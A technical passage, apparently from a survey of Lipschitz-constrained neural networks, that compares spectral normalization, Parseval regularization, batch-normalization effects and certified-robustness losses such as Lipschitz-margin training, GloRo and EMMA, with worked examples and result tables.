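| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Clipping, precise version | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 34.8% |
| Clipping, smooth version | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
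| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 36.2% |
| Spectral normalization, four times the training text | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

Even modest caps compound across layers. A feed-forward block has two weight matrices, so a cap of 16 lets its Lipschitz constant exceed 200. The constant of an attention block also grows with the activations, which can grow from layer to layer. Dividing any plausible margin by $10^{264}$ gives a certified radius too small to be useful.

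The bound is surely very loose. When Newhouse and colleagues ran 393,000 tokens through the last model in the table, the largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. The constraints did let the modified architecture train stably without layer normalization, and it diverged in training without them. Brau and colleagues likewise think Lipschitz control of transformers is more promising for stable training than for certification.

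### The singular values below the largest

The methods in this section all control the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. The other singular values can lie anywhere between zero and the cap, and their final values depend partly on the method. For example, if a matrix has singular values 3 and 1 and the cap is 1, division and projection scale the whole matrix, giving 1 and 1/3, while clipping gives 1 and 1.

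Gouk and colleagues describe their scaled matrix as the closest one that satisfies the cap. This is true if distance is the spectral norm of the difference, though the clipped matrix is equally close by that measure. If distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between weights, clipping gives the closest matrix, a fact Sedghi and colleagues use in their method, and scaling changes the weights more than necessary. Newhouse and colleagues developed their clipping methods to lower the singular values that are too large without changing the rest.

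Scaling down one matrix in a ReLU network without offsets leaves the certified radius unchanged, because the margin and the product bound shrink by the same factor. The radius falls when the singular values that help separate the classes are small relative to the largest ones. Suppose that the direction separating two classes passes through ten layers, each with a norm of 1, and that each layer multiplies it by 1/3. The difference between the two logits then shrinks by a factor of 59,049 while the product bound stays at 1, so the certified radius shrinks with the margin. Training on the classification loss works against this, since raising a useful singular value to 1 increases the margin without raising the bound, but none of the methods here adds any further pressure to raise those values.

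Miyato and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the smaller singular values free. They compared spectral normalization with a penalty that pushes all singular values towards 1. They say this penalty destroys information about the spectrum and forces the network to use directions that it should discard. When they widened the last convolutional layer of the discriminator, the images got worse with the penalty but not with spectral normalization. On the narrower standard network, the two methods performed about equally, with Fréchet distances on CIFAR-10 of 29.0 for the penalty and 29.3 for spectral normalization. In the classifier comparison by Newhouse and colleagues, pushing all singular values towards 1 gave an accuracy within four percentage points of the baseline but not within one.

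The trade-off is different for certificates, because the spread of singular values also affects how tight the product bound is. If each layer has one large singular value and many small ones, the bound is exact only if the layers' top singular directions line up, which is unlikely. Square layers whose singular values all equal 1 need no such alignment because they preserve every length, though the activation functions between them may not.

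## Parseval regularization

The penalties and caps in the previous section act on a matrix's largest singular value. Parseval regularization, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in *Parseval Networks*, pulls all the singular values towards 1, so it also raises the small ones. They wanted every hidden layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product bound would not grow with depth. Weight decay on the last layer would then limit the network's Lipschitz constant. They thought it impractical to compute a spectral norm at every update (the same year, Yoshida and Miyato showed that one round of power iteration is enough), so they looked for a constraint that fixes the norm without computing it.

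### Orthonormal rows

A weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m\le n$, has orthonormal rows if each row has length 1 and every two rows are perpendicular, that is, if $WW^{\top}=I$. All $m$ singular values of $W$ then equal 1. The matrix preserves the length of any linear combination of its rows and maps any vector perpendicular to all of them to zero. Mathematicians call such a matrix a Parseval tight frame, which gives Parseval regularization its name.

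A matrix whose rows all have length 1 can still have a large spectral norm. If it has 256 identical rows, a unit input in the direction of those rows produces 256 outputs equal to 1, so the spectral norm is $\sqrt{256}=16$. Cisse and colleagues make this point to distinguish their method from weight normalization, which controls the length of each row separately.

The penalty for departing from orthonormal rows is

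$$R(W)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|WW^{\top}-I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The diagonal entries of $WW^{\top}-I$ measure how far each row's squared length is from 1, and the others measure how much two rows overlap.

The formula in *Parseval Networks* has $W^{\top}W$ in place of $WW^{\top}$. This is a slip for wide matrices. $W^{\top}W$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns but a rank of at most $m$, so it cannot equal the identity when $m<n$. The slip does no harm, because the two penalties differ only by a constant, which *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) states as a lemma. If the singular values are $s_1,\dots,s_m$, then

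$$\|WW^{\top}-I\|_F^2=\sum_i s_i^4-2\sum_i s_i^2+m,$$

and the other version has $n$ instead of $m$ at the end. Both therefore have the same gradient. For a matrix with more rows than columns, either version pulls the columns towards orthonormality instead.

*Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?* (2018) tests a variant that adds the two penalties, one suited to wide matrices and the other to tall ones. In its experiments, the sum always beat a rule that picked one penalty according to the matrix's shape. But the sum has exactly the same gradient as a single penalty at twice the strength, so any real advantage must come from the doubled strength.

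Researchers have since used the penalty in reinforcement learning. *Plasticine* (2025), which covers methods for maintaining a reinforcement learning network's ability to learn, gives it as $\lambda\|WW^{\top}-sI\|_F$, where $s$ is an adjustable scale. The product $WW^{\top}$ is in the right order for wide matrices.

### One small step per update

The exact gradient of $R$ is $2\beta(WW^{\top}-I)W$. Cisse and colleagues leave out the 2, which only changes the meaning of $\beta$, and take a single step along this gradient after every ordinary training update:

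$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W.$$

Minimizing the penalty fully after each update on the training loss would take too much computation and could move the weights far from the values that update had just produced, so the method takes only one step. Even one step takes a lot of computation for large fully connected layers, so the method applies it to a random 30% of the rows each time.

The effect on singular values is easy to work out. Write $W$ as a sum of terms $s_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$, one for each singular value with its left and right singular vectors. Then $WW^{\top}W$ is the sum of $s_i^3\,u_iv_i^{\top}$. The update leaves the singular vectors alone and changes each singular value separately:

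$$s\leftarrow s\,(1+\beta-\beta s^2).$$

The step leaves a singular value of 1 unchanged, increases smaller nonzero values and decreases larger ones. A singular value of exactly 0 stays at 0. If $s=1+e$ with a small error $e$, the error after the step is about $(1-2\beta)e$.

For the CIFAR networks, Cisse and colleagues chose $\beta=0.0003$ on validation images. When a singular value is close to 1, each step then multiplies its distance from 1 by about 0.9994, so the distance halves in about 1,155 steps. With 50,000 training images in batches of 128, that is about three of the run's 200 passes through the data. Values far from 1 take longer. A singular value of 0.1 needs about 10,000 steps, or 26 passes, to reach 0.9.

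These figures assume that only the penalty changes the weights, but the training loss also changes them at every step. Suppose the loss gradient raises a singular value by 0.0001 per step. The pull back towards 1 is $\beta s(s^2-1)$, which balances the push at $s\approx1.14$. Ten layers in that state have a product bound of about 3.6 instead of 1. A certificate that used the method's target of 1 as the Lipschitz constant would overstate the radius by that factor. Brau and colleagues conclude more generally that a few steps of the penalty bring the matrix only close to orthogonality, so the method does not strictly limit the Lipschitz constant.

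With $\beta=1/2$, the error factor $1-2\beta$ is zero and convergence becomes quadratic. A singular value of 0.9 goes to 0.9855 and then to 0.9997. With this step size, the iteration is the first-order version of an algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971 for finding the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one. The larger step also lowers the threshold above which singular values diverge, to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so in practice one first scales the matrix to a norm of at most 1.

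*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) compares two settings of $\beta$ by applying 50 steps to the same kind of matrix, and shows that the result may be far from orthonormal when $\beta$ is much smaller than 0.5. According to the paper, this matters most when training stops early or the loss gradients are large. The effect appeared in networks trained on handwritten digits, though Parseval training still regularized them usefully.

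### Convolutions and residual blocks

For a convolution, Cisse and colleagues apply the penalty to the reshaped kernel matrix. As the previous section showed, the norm of the whole layer can exceed the norm of this matrix because patches overlap. For a one-dimensional signal and a kernel of width $2k+1$, each input value belongs to at most $2k+1$ patches, so the layer's norm is at most $\sqrt{2k+1}$ times the matrix's norm. If the matrix has norm 1, dividing the output by $\sqrt{2k+1}$ keeps the layer's norm at or below 1.

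On images, the divisor has to be 3 for a $3\times3$ kernel with stride 1. *Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) instead divided by $\sqrt{2k+1}$ in its own implementation, where $k$ is the kernel size. For a $3\times3$ kernel that is $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, which is too small and still allows a norm of 1.13 per layer.

With the correct divisor the bound holds, but it can be loose. For example, a kernel whose only nonzero weight is 1 just copies the image, but after the division the layer shrinks every image to a third of its norm. The constraint therefore makes the rows of the reshaped kernel orthonormal but does not make the convolution itself orthogonal, which requires the constructions in a later section.

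Residual blocks need another change. Even if the part inside a block has a constant of 1, adding the input back can double it, and twelve such blocks allow a factor of 4,096. Like the constrained transformers in the previous section, Parseval networks use a weighted average instead of the sum,

$$\alpha_1 x+\alpha_2 g(x),\qquad \alpha_1,\alpha_2\ge0,\quad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=1,$$

whose constant is at most $\alpha_1+\alpha_2=1$ if $g$ has a constant of at most 1. The network learns the weights. After each update, they are generally no longer a valid pair, so the training procedure replaces them with the nearest one. For example, $(0.7,\,0.5)$ becomes $(0.6,\,0.4)$. Lassance and colleagues simply fixed both weights at 0.5.

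### What the first experiments measured

Cisse and colleagues first checked the singular values of the weight matrices in a fully connected network with four hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10. With Parseval regularization, the values clustered tightly around 1. Ordinary training gave a wide spread, with almost as many small values as large ones, and weight decay drove many values close to zero.

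In the fourth hidden layer, 99% of the variation in activations lay in 0.5% of the 2,048 dimensions (about ten) with weight decay, and in 56% of them with Parseval training. Cisse and colleagues see this as better use of the network's capacity. Tsuzuku and colleagues consider it a weakness, because a layer that must keep all its singular values near 1 cannot discard features it does not need, and such features may be a source of adversarial perturbations. Neither group tested its interpretation directly.

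The main experiments used wide residual networks with 28 layers. To measure robustness, Cisse and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. They stated the size of the perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The table converts it to a share of the image's Euclidean length and gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training:

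| Training | Clean | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (weight decay, dropout) | 95.63% | 90.16% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| Orthonormal rows only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 88.56% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| Orthonormal rows and weighted averages | 96.28% | 93.03% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |

Full Parseval training gave the best accuracy in every column, with no loss on clean images, and the networks learned faster. Under attack, it raised accuracy by about three to five points at the middle noise levels and two at the highest. Orthonormal rows alone did worse than ordinary training at the highest noise level, so part of the benefit came from the averaging in the residual blocks. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at 1% noise rose more, from 44.62% to 55.41%.

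Adversarial training helped more than Parseval training at high noise. In the last column, it raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 67.21% to 84.87%, and adding Parseval training made almost no difference (84.53%). On CIFAR-100, the combination reached only 39.56%, against 51.78% for adversarial training alone. The test favours adversarial training, though, because it uses a one-step attack and these networks were also trained on examples from one.

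All the figures are accuracies under a single-step gradient attack, which is weak because it misses many perturbations that a longer search would find. Cisse and colleagues reported no certified radius or accuracy, although they designed the method to control the Lipschitz constant.

Lassance and colleagues repeated the method on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and ten random seeds per setting. They preferred a much larger $\beta$ of 0.01, at which an error in a singular value halves in about 34 steps. Parseval training also improved their networks' clean accuracy. Against both the one-step attack and DeepFool, combining Parseval training with their own penalty, which limits how much each layer can change the distances between examples of different classes, gave the strongest results. However, when they switched off 40% of the neurons at random during testing, the Parseval networks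 did worse than ordinary ones.

### A harder test on house numbers

Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the norm penalties with a method of their own under a stronger attack. They used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, and the 16-layer wide residual network that Cisse and colleagues had used on it. For Parseval training and the spectral norm penalty, they kept the strengths from the original papers. Their own method, Lipschitz-margin training, raises the scores of the wrong classes during training in proportion to the network's Lipschitz bound. The attack, by Carlini and Wagner, runs an optimizer for 100 iterations to find a perturbation that changes the answer. The table gives each network's accuracy by the Euclidean size of the perturbation, with pixels running from 0 to 1:

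| Size of perturbation | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
| 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

Neither penalty did noticeably better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues give no spread over repeated training runs, so the differences among these three methods mean little. Margin training did far better at every size but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It was also the only one of the four methods for which they could certify more than half the test images at a radius above 0.029.

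The poor performance of Parseval training contradicts the 2017 results less than it seems to. On SVHN, the original gains were small even under the one-step attack. At 1% noise, accuracy was 93.55% with Parseval training and 92.71% without it, and Parseval training slightly lowered clean accuracy. A stronger penalty might have done better, since the settings came from papers with other aims. But the method's inventors had tuned it for this dataset and architecture, and it made no difference under a strong attack.

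Tsuzuku and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the penalties do not enlarge the margins, because they leave the classification loss unchanged. The other is that the networks contain batch normalization layers, which can cancel the constraint on the weights. The experiment changes both factors at once, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from each. However, there is separate evidence for the batch normalization explanation.

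### How batch normalization cancels the constraint

Batch normalization standardizes each channel of a layer's output. During training, it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned offset. When training is over, the mean and the variance $\sigma_i^2$ become fixed numbers, namely running averages from training. As the previous section noted, the layer is then linear, and its norm is the largest factor by which it scales any channel. With $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this is

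$$\max_i\ \frac{|\gamma_i|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}.$$

Suppose a convolution feeds into this layer, and we divide the convolution's weights by 10. The convolution's norm and the standard deviation of each output channel both fall by a factor of 10. Because the normalization layer divides by that standard deviation, its norm rises by a factor of 10. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, the two layers together compute the same function as before. A penalty on the weights alone can therefore fall to any level without changing the network's sensitivity.

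The cancellation is particularly simple for Parseval training. If $W$ has orthonormal rows and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the normalization layer, then $DW(DW)^{\top}=D^2$, so the Lipschitz constant of the pair is exactly the norm of $D$, even though $W$ satisfies its constraint perfectly. Channels with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a scale of 1 would make this constant 20. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that Cisse and colleagues, like Yoshida and Miyato, left normalization layers out of their analysis.

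In *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024) trained a small network on handwritten digits and clipped the norm of its convolution to lower and lower values. The norm of the batch normalization layer rose as the cap fell, and the norm of the two layers together decreased only slightly. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with every convolution clipped to 1, some pairs of convolution and normalization layers still had norms much larger than 1.

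Batch normalization does not always fully cancel the effect of a penalty. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reports that penalizing the convolutions of a similar network on CIFAR-100 also reduced the norm of each convolution combined with its normalization layer. This is consistent with the argument above, since batch normalization rescales one channel at a time and can therefore undo a change in the size of the rows but not in the angles between them. The effect of a penalty that makes rows overlap less remains after normalization.

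There are three ways to deal with the problem: include the normalization layers in the bound, cap them, or remove them. Tsuzuku and colleagues include them, computing the norm of each convolution together with its normalization layer instead of multiplying two separate norms. The joint norm can be much smaller. If a layer scales two channels by 1 and 0.1, and the normalization scales them by 1 and 10, the separate norms multiply to 10, but the pair leaves its input unchanged and has a norm of 1.

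Capping the normalization layers separately can ruin training for the same reason. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks with these layers forced to a norm of 1 tended to diverge or never began to learn. The remedy there is a cap that the network learns, with a penalty that keeps it low. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared several options on CIFAR-10. In all but the first row of the table, they clipped every convolution and fully connected layer to a norm of 1. The last two columns give accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack and under the attack by Carlini and Wagner:

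| Treatment of batch normalization | Clean | Gradient attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone, no clipping anywhere | 94.77% | 22.15% | 13.85% |
| Left alone | 95.28% | 24.48% | 24.31% |
| Capped separately | 90.59% | 25.97% | 41.50% |
| Capped together with the convolution | 94.63% | 25.02% | 33.77% |
| Removed | 92.08% | 41.37% | 56.28% |

Clipping the weights while keeping batch normalization raised accuracy under the gradient attack by only two points. Removing the normalization layers as well raised it by another 17 points and lowered clean accuracy by about three. This supports the second explanation of the SVHN results, although these are again accuracies under attack, and the network still used the ordinary loss function.

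Removing batch normalization makes training harder. Without it, the same network reached clean accuracies between 19.8% and 88.8% with four other methods of limiting the norms. A larger architecture, Deep Layer Aggregation, did no better than guessing when trained without batch normalization, whichever method limited its norms.

All of this concerns trained networks, whose normalization statistics are fixed. When the statistics come from the current batch, each output depends on the other inputs in the batch, and the layer is not linear. For that case, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the Lipschitz constant from a whole batch to its outputs can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and there are no activation functions. Their proof compares two nearly identical batches.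 In one, the inputs are linearly dependent and remain so through every layer. In the other, a tiny perturbation breaks the dependence, and repeated normalization enlarges the difference until the outputs are far apart. A certificate that uses fixed statistics remains valid, but a Lipschitz bound of 1 derived from the weights does not carry over to a network that normalizes each test batch by its own statistics.

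## Lipschitz-margin training and its successors

The methods so far act on the weights and leave the classification loss unchanged. They target only the product bound, but the certified radius also depends on the margin, which is divided by $\sqrt2$ times that bound. If every layer of a network has norm 1 and the margin on some image is 0.001, the certified radius for that image is about 0.0007.

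Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can fall without any increase in the certified radius. It is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Suppose a network with a product bound of 2 gives an image logits $(4,2,1)$, where the first class is correct. The correct class has a probability of 0.844, so the loss is 0.170. Doubling the last layer lowers the loss to 0.021 but leaves the certified radius at 0.707, because the margin and the product bound both double. A norm penalty falls when the layer is scaled down, which doesn't change the radius either. When training uses both, part of the trade-off between them therefore concerns only the scale of the weights. A loss meant to enlarge certified radii has to contain both the margin and the product bound.

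### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues put the product bound inside the cross-entropy. The user chooses a target radius $c$, and each training step then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on an image and read off its logits.
2. Estimate the product bound $L$ with one round of power iteration per layer. Batch normalization layers count with their running averages, as they will after training.
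3. Add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every logit except that of the correct class.
4. Apply the softmax and cross-entropy to the altered logits.
5. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights, including the part that comes through $L$.

Step 3 rearranges the certificate. After the addition, the correct class still has the largest logit exactly when the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,cL$, which is the condition for a certified radius above $c$. The sharper last-layer formula works the same way, with $c\,L_{\text{sub}}\|w_t-w_i\|$ added to logit $i$, where $t$ is the correct class.

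Step 5 sets this apart from simply demanding a larger margin. Let $p$ be the softmax probability of the correct class after the addition. The derivative of the loss with respect to $L$ is $\sqrt2\,c\,(1-p)$. For a plain chain of layers, where $L$ is the product of the norms $\sigma_k$, the gradient that reaches layer $k$ through $L$ is

$$\sqrt2\,c\,(1-p)\,\frac{L}{\sigma_k}\,u_kv_k^{\top},$$

with $u_k$ and $v_k$ the top singular vectors from power iteration. This is a spectral norm penalty whose strength depends on the data. It is strong while many images fall short of the target and fades as $p$ approaches 1. It also acts on the product of the norms. Moving scale from one layer to another gains nothing, so the objection that Gouk and colleagues raised against penalizing a sum does not apply.

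With $c=0$ the method is ordinary training. If $c$ is extremely large, the added term dominates the logits of any network whose output depends on its input, so the best solution is a constant function. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and a loss equal to the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.30 for ten classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe the method as an interpolation between the original, expressive network and constant functions. The distance between differently labeled images also limits how large a useful $c$ can be. If two such images lie a distance $d$ apart, no classifier can be correct on both and robust beyond $d/2$ at both, because the balls around them would overlap.

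Tsuzuku and colleagues needed two additional measures to keep training stable. They raise $c$ linearly from a small value to its target over the first five passes through the training data (epochs). They also scale the addition by

$$\alpha=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,cL}\right),$$

or by 0 if the network misclassifies the image, and treat $\alpha$ as a constant when computing gradients. The addition can then lift the runner-up to a tie with the correct class but never past it, and a misclassified image gets the ordinary loss.

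Lipschitz-margin training raised the small digit classifier's median certified radius from 0.012 under ordinary training to 1.02. This guarantee exceeds the perturbation of 0.97 that DeepFool needed to fool the ordinarily trained network. The guarantee is much weaker when a perturbation is measured by its largest change to any pixel, because a Euclidean length of 1.02 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by only 0.036. Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of digits against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel with the same architecture, though their method required far more computation.

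Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the house-number network from the previous section with $c=0.01$. With $c=0.1$, and with some convolutions replaced by pooling layers that have a smaller norm, the median certified radius rose above 0.08 and accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

### GloRo and the extra class

The GloRo method (for "globally robust") of Leino and colleagues leaves the original logits alone and adds one more, written $\perp$. Let $j$ be the class that the network predicts and $K_{ji}$ the Lipschitz constant of the difference between logits $j$ and $i$. For a target radius $\varepsilon$, the extra logit is

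$$F_\perp(x)=\max_{i\ne j}\bigl(F_i(x)+\varepsilon K_{ji}\bigr).$$

This adds to the rival's score the largest possible change in the gap. If the predicted class still scores higher than $\perp$, no rival can overtake it within $\varepsilon$, and the prediction is certified. Otherwise $\perp$ has the highest score, and the method cannot certify the prediction. For $K_{ji}$ the method can use either $K_j+K_i$ or the tighter $\|w_j-w_i\|\,L_{\text{sub}}$, both from the first section.

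The extended network classifies an image correctly only if the original network does and has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Its ordinary accuracy is therefore the certified accuracy of the original network, so any method of training a classifier can be used to train for certified accuracy. Leino and colleagues append a zero to each label, since $\perp$ is never the correct answer, and minimize cross-entropy. They often train with a slightly larger radius than they test with, such as 1.74 for a test radius of 1.58 on digits, which leaves room for the smaller margins on new images.

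The name comes from a property of the extended network as a whole. If $\perp$ is built for a radius of $\varepsilon/2$, any two inputs that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart and both receive a real class must receive the same one. Their midpoint lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of each, so the original network must give the midpoint the same class as both. Regions with different real classes are therefore separated by a band at least $\varepsilon$ wide where the output is $\perp$. No ordinary classifier has this property, since inputs on either side of its decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

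Leino and colleagues got higher certified accuracy from a loss in two parts. They modelled it on TRADES, a loss from adversarial training that weighs correct predictions against stable ones. It is

$$\text{CE}(F,y)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the original network and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs of the original and the extended network.

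If $p_\perp$ is the softmax probability of the extra class, adding that class multiplies every other probability by $1-p_\perp$. The cross-entropy of the extended network is therefore the ordinary cross-entropy plus $-\log(1-p_\perp)$. The divergence of the extended distribution from the original is also $-\log(1-p_\perp)$, so $\lambda=1$ gives the one-part loss, and other values change the weight on certification. The formula in the GloRo paper has the two distributions in the opposite order, which by the usual convention would make the divergence infinite, because the original network gives $\perp$ no probability. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.2. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they raised it from 1.2 to 10 over 800 epochs.

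With a large $\lambda$, the network can lower its total loss by becoming more certain of a wrong prediction, because the second part of the loss does not depend on the correct label. Leino and colleagues describe this part as assuming that the prediction is right. Suppose the logits are $(2,4,1)$, the first class is correct, the product bound is 2 and the target radius is 0.5. Then $p_\perp$ is 0.32, and for any $\lambda$ above $1/0.32$, or about 3.1, the total loss falls when the correct logit goes down. Starting with a small $\lambda$ presumably helps, since the network makes most of its mistakes early in training.

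### Both losses on one input

Return to the image with logits $(4,2,1)$ on a network with a product bound of 2, and set the target radius to 0.5. The amount to add is $\sqrt2\times0.5\times2=1.414$. Lipschitz-margin training computes cross-entropy on $(4,\,3.414,\,2.414)$, leaving out the stabilizing factor, which is 1 here. GloRo, with the same constant for each pair of classes, computes it on $(4,\,2,\,1,\,3.414)$. The table gives each loss and how strongly its gradient pushes the correct logit up and everything else down:

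| Loss | Value | Correct logit (4) | Runner-up (2) | Last logit (1) | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-margin | 0.566 | 0.432 | 0.316 | 0.116 | 0.306 |
| GloRo | 0.555 | 0.426 | 0.397 | 0.029 | 0.226 |

Plain cross-entropy does not penalize the product bound. GloRo mainly lowers the runner-up class's logit. Leino and colleagues consider this an advantage because it avoids penalizing logits whose decision boundaries are far from the image. However, they did not isolate the effect. Their comparison with Lipschitz-margin training uses figures from different papers, with different architectures and data augmentation.

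Both losses are more than three times as large as cross-entropy, although the image already has a certified radius of 0.707, well beyond the target. Like cross-entropy, they have no threshold beyond which an image stops contributing to the loss. Some extra margin is a useful buffer, but training also tries to increase the margin of images that already have enough. Several later losses try to correct this.

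The effect of doubling the last layer now depends on whether the image meets the target radius. Here it does, and the Lipschitz-margin loss falls from 0.566 to 0.301. For a target radius of 1, which the image misses, the same change raises the loss from 1.419 to 1.939. As the scale grows without limit, the loss goes to zero on images with a certified radius above the target and to infinity on the others, so a network cannot make up for uncertified images by scaling up its weights.

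### Slow training at large radii

In *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki found that Lipschitz-margin training regularizes too strongly when the target radius is large. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits with a target of 1.0. The loss did not fall during the first 30 epochs, and the average margin took about 35 epochs to reach the required size. In another experiment, a network with a target of only 0.5 failed to classify digits at all.

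Ono and colleagues attribute this to raising every wrong logit at once, which can drop the correct class from first place to last and leave it with almost no softmax probability. The problem is worst at the start of training, when the margins are close to zero but the product bound may be large. The quickest way to lower the loss is then to shrink the bound, which also shrinks the logits and pushes the network towards a constant function.

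They raise only the runner-up's logit. If the correct class is still ahead of the runner-up after the addition, it would also be ahead of every other class raised by the same amount, so the condition for a certificate is the same. In the example above, the new logits are $(4,\,3.414,\,1)$ and the loss is 0.474. On digits, the average margin reached the required size by epoch 5 instead of 35. On house numbers, test accuracy was 93.6% with a target of 0.2, against 78.5% for the original method, and 91.2% with a target of 1.0, against 70.0%. An ordinary network scored 97.5%.

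Ono and colleagues measured robustness with the attack by Carlini and Wagner and did not report certified accuracy. On house numbers, their variant withstood the attack better up to a perturbation length of about 0.7, and the original was slightly better beyond that. The comparison may also be unfair to the original, because the algorithm they print for it lacks both stabilizing measures, the gradual increase of $c$ and the factor $\alpha$. Tsuzuku and colleagues had used those measures with a small convolutional network and reached a median certified radius of 1.02 on the same kind of data, so some of the underfitting was probably avoidable without a new loss.

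### EMMA

Penalizing only the runner-up class causes problems when there are many classes. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, tracked the runner-up for each training image under the two-part GloRo loss. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, it changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. When training lowers the runner-up's score, another class becomes the runner-up, so one epoch can undo some of the previous epoch's progress.

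Their loss, EMMA (for "efficient margin maximization"), goes back to raising every wrong logit but gives each class its own amount. For the correct class $y$ and a rival $i$, the radius already certified against that rival is

$$\kappa_i=\frac{F_y(x)-F_i(x)}{K_{yi}}.$$

EMMA limits $\kappa_i$ to the range from 0 to the target $\varepsilon$, calls the result $\tilde\varepsilon_i$, and computes cross-entropy after adding $\tilde\varepsilon_iK_{yi}$ to each rival's logit. There are three cases:

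- A rival that scores higher than the correct class gets no addition, so training first aims for the right answer.
- A rival that is behind, but not far enough behind for a certificate at $\varepsilon$, moves up to an exact tie.
- A rival that already meets the target gets the full $\varepsilon K_{yi}$, as in Lipschitz-margin training.

For the example image and a target of 0.5, both rivals meet the target and EMMA gives the same loss as Lipschitz-margin training, 0.566. For a target of 1, EMMA raises the runner-up's logit from 2 to 4, tying it with the correct class, and the last class's logit from 1 to 3.83. The loss is then 1.045, compared with 1.419 for Lipschitz-margin training. The factor $\alpha$ of Tsuzuku and colleagues is a coarser form of the same idea because it applies one factor to all rivals, which raises both logits by 2 here.

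The gradient has to treat $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ as a constant. Otherwise, for a rival in the tied case, the raised logit $F_i+\tilde\varepsilon_iK_{yi}$ would equal $F_y$, and that rival would contribute nothing to the gradient. Hu and colleagues start the target $\varepsilon$ at a tenth of the test radius, raise it to twice the test radius by halfway through training, and keep it there.

They compared EMMA with the two-part GloRo loss on two fixed architectures. One is a plain convolutional network. The other, LiResNet, is a residual network whose blocks each contain a single convolution and no activation, so that power iteration can estimate the norm of a whole block instead of adding 1 to the norm of its inner part. The certified radius is $36/255$, or 0.141, a common choice in this literature:

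| Network and dataset | Clean, GloRo | Clean, EMMA | Certified, GloRo | Certified, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Convolutional, Tiny-ImageNet | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
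| LiResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

(Hu and colleagues also give the last figure as 30.3%.) Certified accuracy rose in every row, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The gains were larger with 100 or 200 classes than with ten, which fits the explanation about changing runners-up. But clean accuracy on the datasets with more classes fell by two to four points, so EMMA also traded some clean accuracy for robustness. A larger $\lambda$ in the two-part loss might have done the same, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

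Hu and colleagues also tried adding the full $\varepsilon K_{yi}$ to every rival logit from the start. Those networks underfitted, and with weaker data augmentation or a smaller target radius they overfitted instead. Overall they did worse than networks trained with EMMA. This agrees with what Ono and colleagues saw in 2018.

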